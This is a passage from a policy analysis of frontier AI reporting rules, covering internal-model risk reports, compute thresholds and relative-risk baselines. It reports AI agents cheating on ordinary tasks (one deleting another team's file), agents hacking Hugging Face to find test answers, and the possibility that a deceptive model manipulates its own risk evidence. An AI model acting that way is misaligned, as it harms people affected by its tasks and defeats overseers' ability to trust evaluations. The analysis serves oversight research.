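Anthropic's baseline includes unreleased models if the company has published an analysis of their risks. Once it has done so for a powerful internal model, it does not have to publish another analysis for a second model of similar risk, even if both are far more dangerous than anything customers can use. This avoids repetition, since the public already has an analysis of the first model.

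The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly higher, not when staff first use it. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made the determination on 1 May, the analysis would be due by 31 May, three months after use began.

The internal trigger also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which the equivalent trigger for public models includes. The omission matters because safeguards can fail in-house too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. A version without filters would meet the second condition of Delaney and colleagues' proposed test only if the company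 knew the filters were off.

Still, Anthropic's policy has led it to publish information that no law required. In its August 2026 report, the company disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has no plans to release it. Under SB 53, any summary of Model 2's risks would have gone to the state in confidence.

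### Whether a developer can judge its own unreleased model

Each of these tests depends on the developer's judgement of how risky its model is. For a released model, users and independent researchers can find mistakes in that judgement. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals from outsiders, so a regulator may not even know the model exists. New York's register will identify large developers but not the models they use in-house.

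The August report allows a rare comparison between a company's judgement and an outside reviewer's. Anthropic would meet its threshold for the automation of AI research if, among other conditions, it saw or expected AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

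METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below the threshold, and it would be hard to measure the pace of research that precisely.

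Under Anthropic's policy, an outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers models that cross this threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, so a company that places itself just below the threshold can avoid a compulsory check of that judgment. In this case, Anthropic gave METR access anyway. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

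METR had already reviewed the same section of the February report. In May, METR (2026) published the original and an updated version of that review and expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated one. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk but was less sure that the models had stayed below the threshold. This suggests that a capable developer can recognise a large jump such as Mythos Preview but judges less reliably when a model is close to a threshold.

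Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the reviewers' conclusions.

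A regulator could see the redacted material without publishing it. SB 53 does not automatically give California this material, since developers send summaries rather than the underlying test data. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written claims could be used against them later. This argument applies better to outright lies than to favourable readings of ambiguous evidence, which may never be proved wrong. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures, including some alarming ones, but only on the presumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

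Developers also increasingly use AI to do the research behind their risk assessments. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a model capable of deception could manipulate this evidence. The developer might then reach the wrong conclusion in good faith, and an outside reviewer who relied on the same evidence could repeat the mistake.

Outsiders can still assess unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, joined by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues call it the first such assessment across several companies and note that each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

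### Catching small changes that add up

Developers usually release models as distinct versions, but they can change an in-house model every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, while also adding tools and changing how staff use it. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, but the company won't file a new report if it treats each change as immaterial.

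Whether a relative-risk test detects gradual change depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises by one percentage point a week, and the developer considers an increase of five points material. If it compares each version with the previous week's, it will never find a material change. If it uses the version in its last report instead, the increase will reach five points in the fifth week and 13 points by the end of a 13-week quarter.

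The test that Delaney and colleagues propose works in the second way, because it depends on whether risk has increased since the previous report. The developer still has to run the tests often enough to notice an increase. The quarterly report is meant as a backstop for changes that seem minor individually but together make a system much riskier. In the example, a developer that tested only before each quarterly report would discover the change eight weeks late.

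Developers also make variants of an internal model for different purposes. The guide lets a developer report on only the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why its argument covers the others. This saves work, but the developer has to know which variant is the riskiest, and the answer could change from week to week.

Under a more mechanical rule in the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods, so twice as much compute used twice as efficiently counts as a fourfold increase. Small improvements would eventually lead to an assessment, even if no one considered any of them significant. The current policy has no such figure and relies on the regular reports and on Anthropic's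 judgement of what is "significantly" riskier.

Anthropic has also used a fixed model as its baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. With a fixed baseline, small improvements across successive models add up, although someone still has to decide when a model "clearly" exceeds the baseline.

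More frequent checks can be less thorough. Anthropic originally reassessed its models every three months but changed this to six because the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Delaney and colleagues try to avoid this problem by letting developers reuse recent results that are still valid, so a quarterly report on a largely unchanged system needs little new testing.

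Kwon and Casper suggest measures that depend less on the developer's judgment of each change. A regulator could require companies to keep auditable logs of modifications and test results, and inspect them periodically. A law could also require an assessment once staff use of a model had consumed a set amount of computation, known as inference compute. This limit would be hard to evade and would cap how much a company could use a model before an assessment. However, it wouldn't measure how dangerous the model had become.

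## How well training compute tracks risk

Developers can count the operations used to train a model, but that count does not measure how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler accepted this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but still argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. That same year, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds shortsighted and wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Since then, developers have found several ways to make models more capable without much more training compute.

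### The case for counting compute

A compute count is available before training starts, and it is a fair guide to general capability, at least among models of the same generation. The best public check comes from Epoch AI, which estimated models' training compute from their test scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the roughly 50-fold range in compute among the models Epoch checked.

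Individual models can be much further off. DeepSeek-V2, trained with 1.0 × 10^24 operations, had the scores of a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch also fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so the check does not support comparisons between models from different years. Epoch's longer list of large models cannot reliably test whether compute predicts test scores, because Epoch inferred the compute of at least seven of them from those scores.

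Very large training runs are also hard to hide. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted by Transformer, estimated in 2025 that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits, so outsiders can often tell which companies could attempt such a run. But they can't see whether the chips are training a model or answering users' requests, which by one estimate in the Transformer article takes up 44% of OpenAI's compute. A company that wanted a lower official total would probably find it easier to exploit the counting rules than to conceal a data centre.

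The cost of compute keeps most small developers out of scope. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold costs about $14 million at the same price, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

### How many models each threshold covers

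Epoch's last full count, from mid-2025, lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They come from 12 developers, which fits the EU Code's chairs' description of the safety chapter as written for 5 to 15 companies. Epoch listed another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26.

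In spring 2025, Epoch and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) both forecast that these numbers would grow quickly.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

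Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that smaller models would be distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010, and drew as many models from this distribution as it expected developers to produce. The central estimate continues past trends. In the low scenario, investment levels off and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. In the high scenario, investors build a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030 and more than 50 models come that close.

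The two forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch's central count grew by the same percentage each year from 30 in 2027 to 235 in 2030, it would reach about 118 at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's central estimate but within their range. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of models added to rise each year.

Both forecasts are hard to check because developers have disclosed so little since. Epoch expected about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026. Public estimates put the count at perhaps five (those two, Grok 4 and, on weak evidence, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), but the true number could easily be ten.

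The size of the largest run gives a slightly better check. Epoch's central scenario had it growing 4.6-fold a year, so starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, it would reach about 2.3 × 10^27 by July 2026. No publicly known run is close to that size. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing against a low threshold, and his figure is at best a round number. If it is right, growth has been slower than Epoch assumed, but leading models still use ten times the compute of California's threshold.

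The number of reports may rise faster than the number of models in these forecasts. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built the second from the first. A developer covered by SB 53 must report again for each substantially modified version. Epoch's forecast also covers only notable models. Epoch considered only 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations to be notable, although the gap should be smaller for models near the frontier.

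### Better training methods

In 2025, the companies that used the most compute did not always get the best models. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In You's view, OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

One reason is reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, so they were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

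California and the EU both count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but this stage initially added little to the total. According to Transformer, it offered gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs for a tiny fraction of the cost, so a model could become more capable without its compute total rising much. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If OpenAI had started from that model and used as much compute again on reinforcement learning, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^25, still below California's threshold. Compute totals should reflect these gains better as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and Transformer reported in 2025 that its cost was already becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

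Pretraining itself may also be getting more efficient. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would leave a model equally uncertain. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, its models' perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

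The implications for compute thresholds depend on the cause. If OpenAI used much more training compute, its new models are further above 10^26 operations and the threshold covers them as intended. If it got better models from the same amount of compute, other developers may soon match today's leading capabilities with training runs below the threshold.

There is some support for both explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a series of larger runs. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls efficiency a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research. Even on gw's account, research explains part of the jump. Loss figures alone can't show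 how much, and they come from a single company.

OpenAI published the data because it wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. For deciding which models to cover, compute has one clear advantage over loss because it includes reinforcement learning, though it gives each operation there the same weight as one in pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

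### Distillation and cheap modifications

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is another way to get a capable model with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the main gaps in compute thresholds, because the small model may be about as capable as the larger one while staying below the thresholds. The gap is wider because neither California's nor the EU's counting rules expressly include the compute used to train the larger model.

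There is much less public evidence about the limits of distillation than about better training methods. Based on their size, Epoch believes that OpenAI's small reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It is unclear how much their performance depended on OpenAI's larger models. A strong, inexpensive model is not necessarily distilled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

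The gap probably matters least when a company distils a model it has already reported on, because the regulator then knows something about the larger model's dangerous capabilities. It matters more when another developer distils the model, because that developer may never have tested for those capabilities and the smaller model does not necessarily inherit the original's safeguards.

Modifying a model takes even less compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically requires under 1% of the compute used in pretraining, far below the one-third threshold at which a company normally becomes responsible for a modified model in the EU. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could change its risk substantially while adding very little to its compute total.

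### Compute spent on using a model

Models can also become more capable after training if users let them work for longer, try a problem many times, or look things up. None of this inference compute counts toward either threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, and that this threatens the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute.

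Running a model takes far less compute than training it. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. Generating 10 million tokens on one problem would take about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of California's threshold.

The extra computation helps only up to a point. The same paper reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But according to the paper, someone running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute probably could not make good use of most of it. Performance tends to plateau, and getting past a plateau takes substantial work by researchers and engineers. A small group with an old model therefore could not expect to match a leading company just by paying for more computing time.

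Evidence from newer models suggests that inference compute matters, but does not isolate its effect. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers scaled up inference, used more reinforcement learning and introduced models that write out their reasoning, all within a few months of each other. Progress did not speed up on one of Epoch's four measures, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models had little opportunity to benefit from working longer.

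In a 2026 experiment, Epoch researchers had GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, attack six versions of the Firefox browser. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anyone with the model and the money could attempt the same attack, whether GLM 5.3's training compute is above or below 10^26 operations.

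Lawmakers could not easily fix this by adding inference compute to the count, because the total would then depend on how people use the model. A developer deciding whether it must report cannot know that in advance.

### Specialised models

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned about smaller, specialised models. The thresholds have so far missed these models. Epoch searched for biology, audio generation and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found no publicly disclosed examples.

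A model that only designs proteins would fall outside SB 53 and the EU's rules even if their compute thresholds were lower. SB 53 applies to foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and the EU's duties apply to general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has an equivalent.

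General models are taking over some of the work, which makes the omission a little less serious. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding. But this evidence is about ordinary research, and someone planning an attack might use a general model to operate a specialised one. A report on the general model would cover that danger only if its developer had tested the two together.

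### Tendencies to misbehave

A model's risk depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. There is little reason to expect good behaviour to rise or fall with compute, because it depends so much on what developers reward during training. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan released test results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat when given ordinary tasks. Its figures are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

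| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from both news articles.

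The training compute of the eight models in the table, including Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, is not public, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how closely cheating tracks it. The results are still awkward for a compute threshold. If all eight models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold treats them alike, even though one cheated almost 80 times as often as another. If Gemini 3.8 Flash was trained with less, SB 53 does not cover the model that cheated most.

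The developer seems to matter a lot, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But models from the same developer can also differ. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often.

These rates don't rank models by danger, because a weak model that often cheats may do less damage than a strong one that rarely does. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were cheating by looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and their hacking skill made this serious. Tests may also miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, which used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its results are lower-bound estimates.

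### Large models that add little risk

A compute threshold can also require reports on models that are large but not especially dangerous. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 operations includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although it classes all three as speculative. The Commission normally treats such models as general-purpose, so it would presume that those above the threshold pose systemic risk. They might help someone deceive the public, but it is hard to see how they would help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

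The list also includes older models such as Inflection-2, from 2023. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models that are far behind the frontier but still covered in the EU.

In November 2026, after Amodei had called for federal legislation on AI safety, Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage.

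There is no good public figure for what a report costs, but the duties give some idea. In California, a small frontier developer owes a page of basic facts, which costs next to nothing. An EU Model Report takes more work, because the developer has to run evaluations and may have to give outside experts 20 business days or more for theirs. If this occupies four people for three months at $20,000 a month each, it costs $240,000, or less than 2% of the roughly $14 million cost of reaching the threshold. The developer could afford that, although a delayed release might cost it more than the salaries.

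The burden on regulators could be heavier. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain governments' capacity to monitor and enforce the rules. If an official needed 20 working days to read each Model Report and ask questions about it, the 165 models in their central forecast would take 3,300 working days, or about 15 years of one person's work. The AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 could do this work over several years, but not if it also tested many of the models itself. Reviewing mediocre models would also leave the unit less time for leading ones.

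### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these points. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as an initial filter rather than to rank models, and to use evaluations and other evidence to decide what a developer must do about a model's risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) likewise justifies the threshold because it easily identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly", and draws further scrutiny to them.

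The evidence supports this defence fairly well when compute is used to identify companies. Training a frontier model still takes an enormous amount of compute, and the 12 developers on Epoch's list include all the best-known American ones. Once a large company has trained one frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a framework and report on internal use, even if compute is a poor guide to which of its models is the most dangerous.

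The defence is weaker when the threshold is used to find dangerous models. Including some harmless models matters little if a later step sorts them out, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses may get no scrutiny. In the EU, the Commission can correct this by designating a model below 10^25 operations. California's short reports put little burden on the developers of harmless models, but the state has no such remedy for missed ones. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside its reporting rules until the Legislature changes the law. Hooker's criticism therefore applies with more force to SB 53 than to the AI Act.

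It will also apply more strongly over time. At the 16-month halving rate that the Reason Foundation cites, a capability that took 10^26 operations in September 2025 would take less than 10^25 by early 2030. If the halving time were eight months, developers would reach that point around the end of 2027, about a month before the earliest date California could normally bring a new threshold into force.

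## How comparisons with released models can mislead

Unlike a model's training compute, its result on a relative-risk test depends on which released models it is compared with. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on what other companies have released.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a developer tests how much a new model helps people without laboratory training to write a protocol for growing a virus. With the model's help, 30% of volunteers succeed. The developer could compare that result with any of these baselines:

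| Baseline | Volunteers who succeed with it | Difference for the new model | Is the new model riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 10% | +20 points | Yes |
| The developer's own released model | 24% | +6 points | Yes |
| The best model with downloadable parameters | 28% | +2 points | Only if two points are material |
| The most helpful model anyone has released | 36% | −6 points | No |

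The riskiest model on the market is always the most lenient of these baselines. The developer's own releases are a stricter baseline if a rival has released a riskier model. If the developer's own model is already the riskiest, the two baselines are the same.

Existing rules and proposals use several of these baselines. The EU Code's reporting exemption in practice has signatories compare a new model with their own earlier ones, while its security exemption uses any downloadable model as the comparison. SB 53 disregards information that people can get without a foundation model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed company policies and found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline is a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

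*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended asking whether foundation models add to the risks that society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. This works well for measuring the total danger AI has added, but not for deciding which models need only a short report, because almost no current model would qualify. In the example, both the new model and its predecessor help people far more than a search engine does. The predecessor is a more useful baseline for deciding how much to report, provided the regulator already has a full report on it.

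A rule's effect also depends on whether it states the permitted difference in relative or absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. A rule that allowed a 10% relative increase would permit the largest absolute increase where the danger was already greatest. It would let a weak model's success rate rise from 1% to 1.1%, but a strong model's from 60% to 66%.

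A baseline model can also become unavailable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. If the most helpful model in the table runs only on its developer's servers and the developer withdraws it, the new model becomes the most helpful one available. The EU Code does not require a reference model to still be on the market, so a signatory could justify a new model by comparing it with one it retired a year earlier for commercial reasons.

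Waiting can have a similar effect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes comparing downloadable models with the best closed ones. Models that exceed the closed frontier would need the most intensive evaluation, while those well below it would need only simplified checks. A company could hold back a dangerous model for a year, until closed models had moved well ahead, and then release it with only the simplified checks. The delay would help if society used the year to improve its defences, but the rule would not require anyone to check whether it had.

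### Small increases that add up

Suppose each new model may score 2% higher than its reference model, and then becomes the reference model for the next. After ten models, the permitted score is:

1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 times the original

After ten models, the permitted score would have risen by about 22%, although no single comparison would have shown an increase of more than 2%. A developer that released a model every two months would reach that increase in 20 months. After 35 models, the permitted score would have doubled.

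The risk could grow much faster than the score. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model completes each one correctly 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack 11% of the time (0.8^10). If its success rate on each step rises by 22%, to about 97.5%, it completes the whole attack 78% of the time.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small additions to risk could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that total risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

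The EU Code permits each new model an immaterial increase in risk over its reference model, and it sets no limit on the total increase over several models. These increases can accumulate only if a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference model for the next one.

The better reading is that a model that skipped parts of the Code's risk assessment cannot serve as the reference for the next one. Unless a reference model was on the market before July 2025, it must have completed the full assessment. In Appendix 2, Samwald and colleagues refer to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies that a model that skipped them has not completed it. Each new model would then have to stay close to a fully assessed one, so a chain of ten models could not drift 22% away from it. But a signatory could reply that its model completed all the steps that applied to it,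 and the Code does not expressly prohibit chains. The AI Office could settle this by publishing its interpretation.

A large enough safety margin could also stop the drift. If a signatory allowed for measurement error by requiring each new model to score 3% below its reference model, the permitted score would fall by 26% over ten steps. If it instead treated a 2% increase as negligible, the permitted score could keep rising.

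The separate requirement that risks be acceptable is a firmer limit, because it applies even to a model that qualifies for the exemption. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory defines measurable levels of capability, called risk tiers, for each of the compulsory risks. The tiers stay the same when the reference model changes. If a tier starts at a score of 60, the first reference model scores 52, and each new model scores 2% higher than the last, the eighth new model would reach the tier. The signatory would then need whatever safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier.

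Risk tiers do less to stop a gradual loss of scrutiny. The first seven models in that series could all have skipped outside evaluation, leaving fewer people to notice if the scores were too low. The signatory also sets its own tiers and can change them when it updates its framework.

If chains are allowed, the six-month grace period becomes a bigger problem. Suppose model B relied on model A, and model C relied on B. If A loses its status as a reference model on 1 March because of a serious flaw, the signatory has until 1 September to deal with B, but the Code has no rule for C. If B lost its status only in September, C could keep its exemption until the following March. The AI Office could object that a flaw in A is a reason to doubt B immediately, but that objection would be stronger if someone had checked whether B had the same flaw.

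### When a rival releases a riskier model

If the baseline includes every company's models, one careless release can reduce every company's duties. Suppose 45% of the volunteers in the earlier example succeed when using a competitor's newly released model. Any model with a success rate of up to 45% would then pass a comparison with the riskiest released model, including some that would have failed before that release.

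Several companies have reserved the right to respond to such a release by lowering their own safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's had the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, the company would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

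These clauses concern safeguards, but the same reasoning could apply to reports. SB 53 mostly blocks that reasoning because it does not count foundation models as alternative sources of dangerous information. The EU's rules are more mixed, since a rival's downloadable model can remove the Code's security duties but will rarely qualify as a reference model for the reporting exemption.

Williams and colleagues think it is unclear whether a company may use competitors' models when it assesses its own safety risks under the AI Act. Their doubt is reasonable outside the reporting exemption, because the Code lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a signatory may gather for its risk analysis. A signatory might therefore argue that its model's risks are acceptable because the same help is already available elsewhere.

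The case for comparing a model with its rivals is that a developer's decision affects only the risk its model adds. If anyone can download a model that gives instructions for a weapon, a second company may achieve little by spending months making its own model refuse. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to calculate how likely a particular model is to cause one, but a developer can test whether its model gives more help than another.

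*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for comparing an AI system with the process it will replace when nobody can establish the correct outcomes for either. But when a company releases a second dangerous model, the first usually stays on the market, so its risks don't go away as those of a replaced process do.

The total risk can therefore grow even if the second model is no worse than the first. Accidents are the clearest case. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice seriously harms one user in a million. A rival with 50 million users would have 50 such cases. If a company with 100 million users lowered its safeguards to the same level, it would add 100 more, for a total of 150. For loss of control, if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. For ten such models, it is 9.6%.

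Misuse is less straightforward, because an attacker may need only one model. According to Williams and colleagues, a second model would add no risk if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker might know only the more famous model, or lack the hardware to run a downloadable one.

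Comparing added risk can also make each company look least responsible when the total risk is highest. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 2.97%, and stopping one developer would remove about a third of it. If each had an 80% chance, the total would be 99.2%, and stopping one would only reduce it to 96%. Each could truthfully claim to add just over three percentage points. *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the simpler argument that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's added risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. The 80% example shows that this does not always hold, but the small added risk there is not reassuring, because a catastrophe is almost certain with or without any one developer.

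Courts sometimes hold people liable for harm that would have happened without them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. The worker would have become ill even without the exposure at any one mine, but some courts would hold each of them liable.

The argument from added risk is even weaker for reporting duties. A safeguard that does not reduce the total risk may be wasted effort, but a report on a model that adds no risk can still be useful. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks would want to know how many companies have the relevant capability, how many people use each model, and whether the models share a weakness. If every developer could skip its report by citing the previous developer's model, the government would have a detailed account of the first model and little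 information about the rest.

### What the tests can miss

Even with the right baseline, developers need tests that can tell the two models apart. The Code's comparison relies on "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick to run and typically consist of questions or tasks that a computer can mark.

A test can't show which of two models is more capable once both reach its maximum score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on four of them. A model that answers everything correctly scores 96%. If the reference model already scores 96%, a new model can be far more capable and still appear equal. Delaney and colleagues report that this is increasingly true of traditional tests of broad knowledge, and recommend harder tests that require long chains of reasoning or work. The Code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude a test that every leading model has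 mastered, but the signatory chooses the tests.

A test can also measure the wrong skill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions that multiple-choice exams written for people may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Two models might get the same score on a virology exam even though only one can read a description of a failed experiment and work out what went wrong. Comparing their scores would miss the difference that matters most to an attacker.

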